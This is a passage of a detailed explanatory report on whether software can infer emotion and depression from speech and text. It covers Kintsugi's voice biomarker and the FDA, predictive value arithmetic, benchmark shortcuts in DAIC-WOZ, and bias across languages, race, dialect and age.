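Many people would expect a person's voice to reveal more about their feelings than their words do, especially when they say "I'm fine". Recordings by actors support this idea, but they make the task look easier than it is. In RAVDESS, a widely used collection, 24 professional actors speak the same two sentences in different emotions. Each clip is labelled with the emotion the actor was told to portray, whether or not the actor felt it. Only the voice differs between emotions, and the actors are trying to make each emotion easy to hear.

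Benchmarks with natural speech are more realistic, but they usually have the same problem as Tone Analyzer. An emotion recognition challenge at Interspeech 2025, a speech technology conference, used podcast clips that listeners had labelled. A system could get a perfect score on such a test by matching the listeners' judgments of how the speakers sounded, and still be wrong about how the speakers felt.

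Carlier and colleagues' recordings of daily life show that the voice is much less closely related to emotion outside the laboratory. Earlier research had linked anger, fear and joy to a louder, higher and faster voice, and sadness to a quieter, lower and slower one. In the recordings, the sound of the voice had no significant link with anger or anxiety. Happier people spoke more loudly and paused for less time, but their pitch and speed differed little. The strongest correlation between any feature of the voice and any emotion was 0.23.

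Koch and colleagues compared four ways of turning a recording into numbers. Two use a transcript and two use the audio.

| Input to the model | Contentment | Sadness | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors from RoBERTa | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| LIWC word categories | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Vectors from wav2vec 2.0 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Pitch, loudness and other measures of sound | 0.15 | None | 0.11 |
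| All four together | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

For sadness, the models that used pitch and loudness gave nearly everyone the same score, so there was no correlation to calculate. Different phones and distances from the microphone may have hidden real differences between voices. Koch and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Aaron Weidman and colleagues as evidence that simple measures of sound are of limited use in daily life. Sun and colleagues report that part of that study used the same conversations as theirs to predict students' happiness.

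The wav2vec 2.0 model, which received only audio, did nearly as well as the transcripts. Koch and colleagues think its vectors probably capture some of the words as well as the sound. If so, the results of a product advertised as "voice" analysis may be partly based on what people say.

RoBERTa and wav2vec 2.0 date from 2019 and 2020, and current models that take audio directly may infer feelings more accurately from the same recordings. A vendor could test this by running a new model on recordings like these and comparing its scores with the speakers' own reports. High accuracy on actors' speech or against listeners' labels would not show that the model can tell what speakers feel.

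The recordings in the Texas study were also unusually clean. Koch and colleagues dropped 3,311 recordings in which software detected more than one speaker, which could include a television in the background. Family calls always include a second speaker. The JubileeTV analysis needs 40 seconds of speech, which seems reasonable, since errors in the Texas study generally fell as recordings lengthened to about 30 seconds. But those students were describing their feelings, while a grandmother on a family call may spend the 40 seconds asking about school.

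### Is expressed emotion useful by itself?

Companies that sell tone analysis can reply that they don't need to know what anyone feels. In *Introducing The IBM Watson Tone Analyzer Add-On*, a guest post for the communications company Twilio, Desmarais suggested passing any customer message with an anger score above 0.75 to a human agent. An angry message deserves a quick reply even if its writer has since calmed down. Annotators' labels are the right standard for this purpose, as long as the annotators judge messages much as the company's staff would.

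This is a good argument for customer service, and a care agency could use the same method to find complaints. The argument is weaker for finding patients who need help. Messages like "I'm fine, don't trouble yourself" or "I had a little fall, but there's no rush" would never reach the top of the queue. Patients who complain loudly would get faster replies than patients who apologise for writing. An agency would do better to ignore emotion and train a classifier on which past messages turned out to need a quick response.

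Expressed emotion can also help to describe large groups. The World Happiness Report (2022) gives an example from the COVID-19 outbreak, when researchers used social media posts to track emotions around the world. Averaging over millions of posts removes much of the random error that makes a single score unreliable.

More data doesn't remove systematic error, though, and can make a misleading measure look convincing. Kross and colleagues simulated the effect of adding more Facebook data. The link between emotion words and reported feelings eventually became statistically significant, but in three of the six models it ran in the wrong direction.

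### Tracking one person over time

A more promising idea for home care is to compare a patient only with herself. Her score on a given day can be written as:

Score = her usual score + b × (today's mood − her usual mood) + error

Here b is how strongly the score responds to mood. Subtracting her usual score removes anything that stays the same from call to call, such as a hoarse voice or a taste for gloomy stories. It doesn't remove the error, which includes the effects of a cold, a new phone or a change of subject.

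The types of words a patient uses vary considerably from one speech sample to the next. *Linguistic style as a digital marker for depression severity* describes 744 pairs of speech samples and mood reports from about 22 patients in treatment for depression. Differences between patients accounted for only 14% to 32% of the variation in the types of words they used. The rest was variation within the same patient, though much of it could reflect what the patient was talking about.

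It is still unclear whether software is better at tracking changes in one person's mood than at telling apart the moods of different people. Carlier and colleagues found significant correlations within people and none between them, but they had 1,015 recordings for the first comparison and only 51 people for the second. The correlations between people were often larger, but too uncertain to trust. Even when words could have a different weight for each participant, their models explained only about 10% of the variation in happiness. Koch and colleagues did not test tracking within a person, and their models may have got some of their accuracy by distinguishing generally contented students from the rest. They suggest personalised models as a next step.

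The table shows what these correlations would mean for the patient's Friday calls. It assumes normal distributions, independent errors and a well-established usual score. The last column gives the number of calls after which a lasting change in mood, equal to one standard deviation of her normal ups and downs, would be expected to move her average score by two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. This number is (2/r)², where r is the correlation.

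| Correlation within the person | Source of the figure | Chance that she feels worse than usual when one score is two standard deviations worse than usual | Calls needed to detect a lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Typed text, strongest link | 58% | 400 |
| 0.25 | Words in recordings, strongest link | 70% | 64 |
| 0.32 | Words in recordings, best prediction of happiness | 75% | 40 |
| 0.50 | Hypothetical better tool | 88% | 16 |

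At one call a week, 40 calls take about nine months. Detecting a change twice as large would take only ten calls, but the person who phones every Friday would probably have noticed it by then. Daily recordings would be faster, if the patient agreed to make them.

Many people don't keep up such recordings for long. Carlier's participants made one after only 19% of their mood surveys on average, and made fewer as the study went on, even though they were young and were paid for the surveys. Older people's recordings can have gaps too. In *Grandchild contact and grandparents' positive and negative emotions in daily life* (2026), which used LIWC scores from everyday speech alongside self-reports, only 63% of the grandparents' observations included recording data, partly because participants could delete anything private. If people are less likely to talk when they feel low, the missing recordings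 will often be from those periods, which matter most.

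## Can a voice recording reveal depression?

Suppose the service labels the hypothetical patient's Friday call "signs of depression" instead of "sad". That is a stronger claim, because depression has a clinical standard. Psychiatrists diagnose it when someone has had at least five of nine listed symptoms, such as low mood, loss of interest and poor sleep, for two weeks or more. A clinician can check the criteria carefully using a structured interview called the SCID-5. The label can also change the patient's care. If it is wrong, she might be prescribed an unnecessary antidepressant, which can make an older person more likely to fall. If the service misses depression, a nurse might not ask how she is sleeping.

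Kintsugi, a Californian start-up founded in 2019, spent years preparing software of this kind for medical device review in the United States. It published a large accuracy study and released its model when it closed in 2026, so outsiders can examine its claims in some detail.

### What Kintsugi's software analysed

Kintsugi's *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, a set of slides for US regulators, describes software that needs 20 seconds of audio from a telehealth or care-management call. The software runs in the background while the patient talks, then prompts the clinician to explore further.

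Kintsugi promoted its system as analysing how people speak, regardless of what they say. The idea has some basis, since people with depression tend to hesitate more, pause for longer and speak more slowly. *Exploration of Perceptual Speech Features for Clinical Decision-Support in Mental Health Care* (2026) found that pauses, a flatter pitch and a quieter voice were among the most influential predictors of depression in one set of interviews. But *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA* (Hart, The Verge, 2026) reported that Kintsugi never published which features its own predictions depended on.

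Abramenko, Stein and Vaz describe how they built the released version in *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*. They started from Whisper-Small EN, a model that OpenAI built to transcribe English, and fine-tuned and tested it using speech from about 35,000 people who had also completed questionnaires on depression and anxiety. They say the model uses only the acoustic properties of speech, but this is hard to be sure of, because a model trained to transcribe speech has to represent the words in some form. The Texas researchers had the same doubt about wav2vec 2.0. The slides call the technology "language-agnostic", but the documentation limits the released model to English.

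### The 2025 validation study

Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool to Detect Signals*, tested an earlier version. Three of the five authors worked for Kintsugi and held equity in it. Between February 2021 and July 2022, the team recruited adults in the United States and Canada through Reddit, Craigslist, Facebook and Instagram, and paid them $5 each. Participants answered "How was your day?" aloud on their own devices and completed the PHQ-9, a questionnaire on how often they had experienced nine symptoms of depression. Scores run from 0 to 27, and the team counted 10 or more as moderate to severe depression.

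Of the 85,530 people who enrolled, 21,472 met the eligibility criteria. The team excluded 6,574 of these (31%) because their audio was invalid, then trained the model on 10,442 of the remaining people and tested it on the other 4,456.

The software gave each recording a score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5631 meant "signs of depression detected", and one below 0.4449 meant "not detected". The software recommended further evaluation for the 920 recordings with scores in between, which were 21% of the test set.

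For the other 3,536, sensitivity was 71.3% and specificity was 73.5%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. The 920 undecided cases, which both figures leave out, were probably the hardest. Across the whole test set, the software's result matched the questionnaire's for about 58% of recordings, differed for 22% and was inconclusive for 21%.

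Mazur and colleagues emphasise that the software worked with as little as 25 seconds of speech. But half of the test recordings contained about 58 seconds or more, so the overall rates don't show how well it works with 25 seconds, let alone the 20 seconds mentioned in the company's slides.

*Annals of Family Medicine* published a discussion guide with the study. *Annals Journal Club* (2025) asks how the recruitment and the undecided results affected the findings, and why testing on part of the original sample differs from testing on a completely different population. All the test recordings came from the same recruitment drive as the training recordings. None came from a clinic, where patients might be talking to a nurse about an unrelated problem such as a sore hip.

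### What the rates mean for 1,000 patients

A nurse who sees a flag needs to know how likely it is to be right. This is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the condition:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Prevalence is the share of the whole group that has the condition. Suppose a care agency screens 1,000 patients, 150 of whom are depressed, and the software gives a result for everyone.

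| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed | 107 | 43 | 150 |
| Not depressed | 225 | 625 | 850 |
| Total | 332 | 668 | 1,000 |

Only 107 of the 332 flags are correct, or 32%. The false alarms outnumber the correct flags because most of these patients weren't depressed. An all-clear is right 94% of the time, but 85% of the patients weren't depressed to begin with.

In the study itself, 69.3% of flags were correct. That figure is so much higher because about 45% of the participants scored as depressed. People with depression may have been more likely to volunteer for a study about it. Mazur and colleagues acknowledge that the high share of depressed participants raised the figure, and give 8.6% as the prevalence of major depressive episodes in the United States. The table applies the study's sensitivity and specificity to groups with different rates of depression.

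| Share of patients who are depressed | Correct flags per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36 | 252 | 12% |
| 8.6% | 61 | 242 | 20% |
| 15% | 107 | 225 | 32% |
| 30% | 214 | 186 | 54% |
| 45.6% (the study's test set) | 325 | 144 | 69% |

Undecided results make the tool even less useful. If it gave no answer for 21% of each group, it would flag only 85 of the 150 depressed patients. In its slides, Kintsugi discusses a higher no-answer rate of 35%, alongside a lower bound of 75% for sensitivity and specificity. A tool that only just met those figures would flag 73 of the 150, fewer than half, and raise 138 false alarms.

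The study also judged the software against a questionnaire, the PHQ-9, which makes mistakes of its own. Mazur and colleagues give its sensitivity and specificity as 88%, so some people who score 10 or more aren't depressed and some who score less are. If the software's mistakes are unrelated to the questionnaire's, the software's sensitivity for depression itself drops to about 66% and its specificity to 68%. Among 1,000 patients, 150 of them depressed, it would then correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag 271, so about one flag in four would be right. The PHQ-9 would correctly flag 132 and wrongly flag 102.

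The software is therefore a poor substitute for asking the nine questions. Kintsugi's best argument was that clinicians rarely ask them. According to the slides, clinicians screen for depression in fewer than 4% of US primary care visits, and even a tool that gave no result for 35% of patients would increase screening 15-fold. That is an advantage if the alternative is no screening. But the 15-fold increase is in the number of patients who get a result, and many of those results would be wrong.

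Training on questionnaire answers also limits what the software can add. Abramenko and colleagues cite older adults' tendency to underreport their symptoms as a reason for more objective screening, but their model learned from PHQ-9 scores, many of them self-reported. If an older person with depression denies her symptoms on the questionnaire, her voice becomes a training example of a healthy one.

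### Higher scores in research datasets

Academic papers often report better results than Kintsugi's, but many of those results come from the same few recordings. *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (Ishikawa and Duke, 2026) cites a 2026 review of language-based detection in which 73 of 131 performance estimates used one family of datasets, DAIC. It also cites a 2024 meta-analysis of speech studies in which the most common dataset was DAIC-WOZ, the best-known member of that family. Any flaw in the shared interviews affects much of a pooled average from such studies, even though the average can look precise because it combines many papers.

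DAIC-WOZ contains interviews with 189 Americans. An animated character called Ellie asked the questions, which a person in another room chose from 191 set phrases. The depression labels come from the PHQ-8, the PHQ-9 without its question about suicidal thoughts. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) excluded ten sessions because of documented data problems. It used the dataset only as a benchmark and did not claim clinical readiness.

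Its most instructive flaw is in Ellie's questions. In *DAIC-WOZ*, Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) trained some models only on what participants said and others only on what Ellie said. They scored the models by F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, averaged over the depressed and non-depressed groups. A language model trained only on the participants' words scored 0.72, while the same type of model trained only on Ellie's scored 0.84.

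Ellie asked participants whether they had ever been diagnosed with depression, and those who said yes got follow-up questions such as "do you still go to therapy now". A model can therefore learn to predict depression from these follow-up questions without using the answers. When Burdisso and colleagues gave the model only the second half of Ellie's side of the interview, where most of these questions occur, it still scored 0.84, compared with 0.60 for the first half. They reached 0.90, the highest score to date from text alone on this dataset, by deliberately combining this shortcut with the participants' words.

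Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, found the same problem in two more datasets. In ANDROIDS, a set of Italian interviews, a model that read only the interviewer's words scored 0.98, compared with 0.79 for one that read only the participants' words. They also reported results on DAIC-WOZ's test interviews, which they had not used to choose the models' settings.

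| Model and whose words it read | Development interviews | Test interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Longformer (a language model for long texts), participant | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Longformer, interviewer | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Keyword-based network, participant | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Keyword-based network, interviewer | 0.88 | 0.62 |

The interviewer's questions gave the keyword-based network a small advantage on the test interviews, but gave Longformer none. The large drop in the highest scores from the development set to the test set may matter more. The development set has only 35 interviews, 12 of them with depressed people, so researchers who try many settings on it will find some that do well by luck.

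These experiments used transcripts. Each of Kintsugi's recordings contained one person answering one question, so its results can't have come from an interviewer's follow-ups. A home care call is more like a DAIC-WOZ interview, because an agency worker who is already worried about a patient will ask more about the patient's mood. Software trained on both sides of such calls could learn to detect the worker's concern instead of the patient's depression.

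Ishikawa and Duke cite a review of 66 studies, at least six of which had the same people in the training and test data, so a model could score well by recognising a speaker. Another 16 gave too little information to tell whether they did. Ishikawa and Duke also compared 96 model configurations on E-DAIC, an extended version of the dataset with 275 participants. The configuration that ranked first on the official test set of 56 people ranked 41st on the other participants.

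To get a more dependable figure, they trained a model on all the E-DAIC participants but one, tested it on that person, and repeated this for everyone. The best version had an F1 score of 0.723, with a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 82%. Kintsugi's published rates give almost the same score, although those rates leave out the undecided cases and the two groups differed in how many people were depressed.

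Good results in one dataset also tend to disappear in another. Ishikawa and Duke tested a system with an F1 score of about 0.95 on ANDROIDS on other datasets. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen depressed person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person who isn't depressed. Guessing would give 0.5. For the part of the system that analyses sound, the chance was 0.77 on one Chinese dataset, 0.48 on another and 0.52 on E-DAIC. The change of language may explain some of the drop, but a text model trained on Chinese interviews also did poorly on two other Chinese datasets, with values from 0.42 to 0.67.

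A final test compared passages in which participants talked about their symptoms with passages in which the same people hardly mentioned them. The text model's estimated probability of depression was 0.42 higher on average in the symptom passages, while the audio model's barely changed. Text models therefore seem to rely heavily on people mentioning their symptoms, which is reasonable evidence in a clinical interview but unlikely to appear in a message asking when the nurse is coming. The audio result is harder to interpret, because the scores would stay steady if the model detected depression in the voice regardless of topic, but also if it detected nothing relevant.

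### Did the FDA reject Kintsugi?

In the United States, software intended to diagnose a disease can count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Kintsugi planned to use the De Novo pathway, which is for low- to moderate-risk devices with no equivalent on the market. Before applying, a company can discuss its evidence with the FDA in "pre-submission" meetings. According to its slides, Kintsugi had one such meeting a year from 2022 to 2025, on subjects including the clinical standard, the minimum accuracy and the design of its main study.

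That study was to compare the software with the SCID-5 interview, a better standard than the PHQ-9. BiotechHunter's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pivotal Study*, a copy of the registry entry, lists 1,000 planned participants and an end date of November 2025. DecenTrialz, which reproduces the same record, lists the outcomes as measures of accuracy such as sensitivity and specificity. Neither the company's closing statement nor the documentation for its released model gives the results.

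Even the interview is an imperfect standard. The slides list a kappa of 0.28 for the SCID-5, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This figure probably comes from field trials of the psychiatric manual on which the interview is based, in which two clinicians independently assessed the same patients. Those clinicians used their ordinary interviews, so agreement may well be higher with the SCID-5, which is structured.

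Grace Chang, Kintsugi's founder, described an "upcoming De Novo submission" and asked for faster decisions at an FDA advisory committee meeting on 6 November 2025, according to the FDA's meeting summary, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025). An FDA official at the meeting listed the risks of diagnostic software for mental health, including inaccurate outputs, delays in detecting a crisis and inappropriate treatment.

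Three months later, on 11 February 2026, Kintsugi announced that it was closing. Accounts of why differ:

- Kintsugi's own statement reads "We navigated the rigorous path of FDA De Novo Clearance", which a reader could easily take to mean that the FDA had cleared the product.
- AI Directory reports that the company couldn't get clearance in time.
- Nico, in *4 Years in Limbo*, a newsletter about failed start-ups, describes nearly four years of waiting for clearance, at a cost of more than $16 million, with another $1 million to $4 million needed to finish.
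- Hart reports that the money ran out while the company was "waiting for its final submission", and that federal government shutdowns had slowed the process.
- Innolitics' *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026), an article by a regulatory consultancy, states that Kintsugi never got to file its application.

The last account is very probably right. It fits the FDA's record from November, when the company had not yet made its submission, and the newsletter's report that the company needed more money to finish. None of these sources describes a refusal. The FDA seems never to have ruled on whether the software worked, so the closure isn't evidence that it did or didn't.

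Chang and Innolitics both blame the burden of review, and Innolitics adds that patients go undetected while a product waits. That argument is fair if the product helps patients, but it was still unknown whether Kintsugi's did. Hart also reports that approval can mean freezing an AI model that its developers would otherwise keep improving, though the FDA has a framework for agreeing on future changes in advance, which an official explained at the November meeting.

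Innolitics also describes ways to avoid review, such as marketing a product for "general wellness" or adding a disclaimer that it isn't for diagnosis. Diana Zuckerman, president of a health research centre, told the committee that the line between wellness tools and mental health devices is flawed, because the two overlap and a user's mild problem can quickly become a crisis. A nurse may well respond to "low mood" from a wellness product much as she would to "signs of depression" from a medical device.

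Anyone can now download Kintsugi's model. The company also released *dam-dataset*, which contains the model's scores for its validation and test recordings, along with the speakers' questionnaire results. Researchers can recalculate the model's accuracy from this data, but Kintsugi withheld the recordings for privacy reasons, so outsiders can't check the scores by rerunning the model. Nicholas Cummins, a speech researcher at King's College London, told Hart that open releases often lack the detailed record of training and testing that regulators expect. A company that wanted to take the model back to the FDA would probably have to collect much of the evidence again.

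### What would a trial need to show?

Kintsugi's main study could have shown that the software agrees with clinicians, but not that patients do better when their clinicians use it. The slides offer a case study from one behavioural health company, which reported that it made a 19-fold return on its investment and that clinicians called the tool a "sixth sense", but neither result measures patients' health.

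A correct flag helps only if the patient's depression was undiagnosed, the patient accepts treatment, and the treatment makes a difference. Suppose that half of the 107 depressed patients flagged in the earlier example already have a diagnosis, half of the rest accept treatment, and treatment makes the difference for one in six of those. With these invented fractions, four or five of the original 1,000 people would be better off, while 225 others would have had a false alarm.

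Detecting a benefit that small would take a randomised trial with tens of thousands of patients, or one limited to people at high risk. Zuckerman told the FDA's committee that it should require randomised trials of AI mental health devices. Two other speakers, Rebecca Haigler and Morgan Bailie, asked for evidence on both patients' symptoms and how well they function in daily life. For home care, a trial could randomly assign agencies to use the software or not, then have interviewers who don't know which agencies used it assess every patient after six months. It should also count harms, such as unnecessary prescriptions and crises that staff missed after an all-clear from the software.

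Zabalza-Zudaire, Sayar-Beristain and colleagues (2026) note in *The VOICE-DEP study protocol* that most existing studies record people only once, so there is little evidence on whether voice scores follow a patient's recovery or relapse. Their planned study of voice and speech in medical interviews would help to fill this gap because it includes monitoring over time, but tracking an illness accurately does not necessarily improve its course.

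A trial's result would also depend on what the other agencies did. Software could easily do better than usual care if nobody there screens for depression, but still do worse than having the person who phones every Friday read out the nine questions.

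## Do the results hold across languages and populations?

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from students, social media users and paid volunteers, and most are for English. A tool that works for those people may fail for a patient who speaks another language or dialect, or whose illness affects her speech.

A tool can make larger errors for one group of patients, with some scores far too high and others far too low. It can also shift the whole group's scores in one direction, even when its members don't differ from other people on the trait. In an invented example where every patient has a questionnaire score of 3.0 for neuroticism, a perfect tool would return 3.0 each time.

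| Type of failure | Scores in group A | Scores in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Larger errors for group B | 2.9, 3.1, 2.8, 3.2 | 2.2, 3.8, 2.0, 4.0 |
| Constant shift for group B | 2.9, 3.1, 2.8, 3.2 | 3.4, 3.6, 3.3, 3.7 |

Suppose a care agency treats anyone who scores above 3.25 as highly neurotic. With the larger errors, it mislabels two of the four patients in group B, and with the constant shift, it mislabels all four.

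A constant shift is easier to correct. Once someone has measured it, the vendor can subtract 0.5 from every score in group B. Comparing a patient only with her own earlier scores also removes the shift. Neither method helps with larger errors, because nobody knows whether a particular score is too high or too low.

The usual accuracy figures can hide both problems. Adding 0.5 to every score in group B doesn't change the correlation within that group. A small group also hardly affects an overall figure. For example, a tool that is right for 80% of 950 people and 50% of another 50 is right for 78.5% of all 1,000.

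### Personality scores in other languages

IBM's Personality Insights could analyse text in English, Spanish, Japanese, Korean and Arabic. 那須川, 上條 and colleagues (2018), at IBM's Tokyo laboratory, give its mean absolute error as about 0.09 to 0.12 across these languages in *機械翻訳を利用した多言語文書の筆者の性格推定* (a paper on estimating personality through machine translation). As with the English results, a program that gave everyone the average score could have had much the same error, so these figures don't show that the service could distinguish one Korean or Arabic speaker's personality from another's.

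The service could analyse text in only five languages, but IBM's code documentation lists 11 for its output, including German, French and Italian. A German care agency could therefore get a profile in German, but only of someone who wrote in one of the five input languages. The service also treated regional variants as the parent language, so it did not allow for differences between, say, Mexican and European Spanish.

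An agency could try to get around the limit by translating patients' messages first. The Tokyo team tested this with tweets by 100 Japanese users. They used Microsoft's software to translate the tweets into English, Spanish and Arabic, and scored each version with IBM's model for that language. They then translated the same texts into Japanese and scored them with the Japanese model. The table shows the average difference between the two scores, on a 0 to 1 scale. It omits neuroticism because the Arabic model didn't return a score for it.

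| Trait | Arabic | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.033 | 0.048 | 0.093 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.053 | 0.028 | 0.067 |
| Extraversion | 0.065 | 0.052 | 0.062 |
| Agreeableness | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.106 |
| Average | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.082 |

The largest difference, 0.106, is about four-fifths of the standard deviation for agreeableness among the Twitter users in IBM's English research. A shift of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 21st or 79th.

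Pronouns are part of the explanation. Japanese speakers often leave out "I" and "you", so translation software has to add them in English and may or may not drop them when translating back. When the team translated Japanese tweets into English and back, the rate of first-person singular pronouns fell by 55%, while the rate of second-person pronouns more than doubled. In the invented neuroticism formula used earlier, a 55% drop in the patient's "I", "my" and "me" would lower her score by 0.33 without any change in what she meant.

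那須川 and colleagues then adjusted the scores for such changes in wording. This cut the average difference for English by 36%, which suggests that part of the difference was systematic. But the experiment only compared IBM's models with each other. Nobody completed a questionnaire, and the "English" texts were machine translations, so the results measure consistency between models, not accuracy.

Humantic AI says it supports English, Spanish, Portuguese and "Other Latin Script Based Languages", but acknowledges in a footnote to the last group that "Complete validation studies have not been done for other languages". Finnish, Polish and Vietnamese all use the Latin script, so a customer could easily assume that a language is supported when it hasn't been fully validated.

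### Emotion labels in other languages

There is much more evidence on emotion. Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025) released texts in more than 30 languages for a competition, *SemEval-2025 Task 11*. Fluent speakers had labelled the texts for joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. In *BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025), much of the same team tested general language models on 28 of the languages. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over the emotions, for the best competition entry and for Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from China that was given eight labelled examples.

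| Language | Best competition entry | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Latin American Spanish | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| English | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| German | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Swedish | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Mozambican Portuguese | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Yoruba | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Swahili | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Emakhuwa (a language of Mozambique) | 0.33 | 0.20 |

These scores are not strictly comparable, because the texts differ. The highest score, 0.93, was for Hindi, where annotators wrote emotional sentences specially for the dataset and most sentences had only one label. The English set leaves out disgust. The fairest comparison is between Mozambican Portuguese and Emakhuwa, because the Emakhuwa texts are checked translations of the Portuguese ones. The best score was 0.55 for Portuguese and 0.33 for Emakhuwa. Translation may have blurred some emotional cues, but the most likely reason for the gap is that models were trained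 on far less Emakhuwa.

The labels record perceived emotion, so even a high score would not show that a system could identify what the writers felt. Muhammad and colleagues warn against using systems built on their data for critical decisions about individuals, such as those in health care, without expert supervision.

Extra training helps to a limited extent. Shernazarov, Basnayake and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Topology and Diversity in Multi-Agent LLMs for Multilingual Low-Resource Emotion Detection*, tested small open models on nine of these languages, including Zulu, Tatar and Emakhuwa. When three copies of a model voted on each text, the F1 score was about 0.41 for one model and 0.45 for another. Fine-tuning the copies on labelled examples raised both scores to 0.53. The models date from 2024, and larger current ones may do better.

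Some of the difficulty is cultural. White lanterns suggest mourning to many people in East Asia, but may look peaceful or festive to others. Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Tears or Cheers?*, wrote short scenarios in English, translated them into six other languages and asked native speakers of all seven to choose the emotion the person in each would feel, so the "correct" answer to the same scenario can differ between languages.

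On the text-only scenarios, the answers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched those of English speakers 62% of the time, but those of Japanese speakers only 30%. For OpenAI's older GPT-4o, the figures were 54% and 43%. The test is deliberately hard, because the team kept only scenarios for which models had given different answers in different languages. Having 14 emotion categories also makes errors more likely than a choice between "sad" and "calm" would.

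Models also chose agitated emotions too often and quiet ones too rarely. Claude chose anger, fear, disgust and pain about 11 percentage points too often. A care agency using such a model could overlook quietly sad patients.

Speech raises similar problems. *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* (2026) describes a model trained on 100 hours of English speech and then adapted to Mandarin. With only an hour or two of Mandarin recordings, the adapted model did better than models trained on the Mandarin alone, so some vocal signs of emotion carry over between the two languages. It was better at judging how agitated a speaker sounded than how pleasant the emotion was. This is a weakness in a mood tool, because an excited patient and a frightened one can both sound agitated.

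*ERM-MinMaxGAP* (2026), a test of recent language models that accept audio, found that English was generally the easiest language and Japanese the hardest. A model's gap in accuracy between men and women could also be smaller in one language and larger in another, so a fairness test in English is weak evidence of how fair a tool is to women who speak Japanese.

### Race and dialect

People who share a language can still differ in how their words relate to their mood. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024), 868 American adults shared their Facebook posts and completed the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire. Half were Black and half were White, and the groups were similar in age and gender. White participants with more severe depression used "I", "me" and "my" more, but Black participants' use of these words was unrelated to depression.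 Five groups of negative words, including those about worthlessness and not belonging, showed the same pattern.

The team also trained models to predict depression severity and tested them on people whose posts they had not used for training. The table shows the correlations with questionnaire scores.

| Model trained on posts by | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
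| White participants | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black participants | 0.20 | 0.13 |

At a correlation of 0.39, a model places about 63% of people on the correct side of the median, compared with only about 54% at 0.13. This gap is the first kind of failure, larger errors for one group. A vendor's offer to collect more diverse training data may not fix it, because a model trained entirely on Black participants' posts was no better at scoring other Black participants.

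Two replies dispute what this means. Wang (2024), in *Large language models for depression prediction*, finds it odd that the model trained on Black participants worked better on White ones, and criticizes the paper for omitting details such as the size of the test sets. With about 434 people in each group, chance could explain the difference between 0.20 and 0.13, but not between 0.39 and 0.13. Wang also argues that a properly fine-tuned language model might have found signals that the team's simpler methods missed.

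De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, points out that Facebook posts are public, and that Black people who expect prejudice may show signs of mental illness only in private conversations. This is a good reason not to conclude that depression leaves no trace in Black Americans' language. But it doesn't solve the problem for a vendor whose model was trained on public posts, since those signs may be missing from the training data.

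*Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025) later tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, on DAIC-WOZ, the private interviews with the animated character Ellie. GPT-4o-mini detected depression better than a fine-tuned RoBERTa-type model and had a smaller gap between men and women, but gaps between racial groups remained, even when the prompt told it to treat everyone equally. The size of those gaps is very uncertain. Only three Hispanic participants had depression, so detecting one more or one fewer of them changes the sensitivity for that group by 33 percentage points.

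Counting "I" can also fail as a measure of depression for grammatical reasons. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* found no significant link between first-person pronoun use and depression severity in Korean speech. Korean speakers, like Japanese speakers, often omit "I". The study covered only people with bipolar disorder, which may also have weakened the link.

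Dialect is a real example of a shift in one direction. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) studied tweets from Los Angeles in African American Vernacular English, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar, in which "they be late" means they are often late. Black annotators who spoke the dialect judged the tweets that had many of its features, and the team treated their judgments as the standard.

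SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, detected anger in 25% of anger-free tweets in general American English and in 60% of anger-free tweets with many dialect features. The 60% is partly due to the researchers' very low threshold for counting an emotion as present. But GPT-4o-mini, which returned labels directly, also detected false anger 2.8 times as often in the dialect tweets as in the general American English ones, and missed joy four times as often.

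Swear words and slurs explain some of this, because they influenced the models and the annotators from outside the community more than the annotators who spoke the dialect. The sample was small (875 tweets and three annotators who spoke the dialect), and the tweets are from 2010 to 2014. Patients probably swear less in messages to a care agency than people do in tweets. Even so, an agency that used such a classifier to find complaints could wrongly mark many Black patients as hostile.

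### How age and illness change speech

Home care patients are often old and usually ill, and many common conditions change the features that mood software measures. The effects in the table are typical, but they vary a lot from person to person.

| Condition | Effect on voice or wording | Possible wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Old age | Rougher, less steady voice and slower speech | Low energy or sadness |
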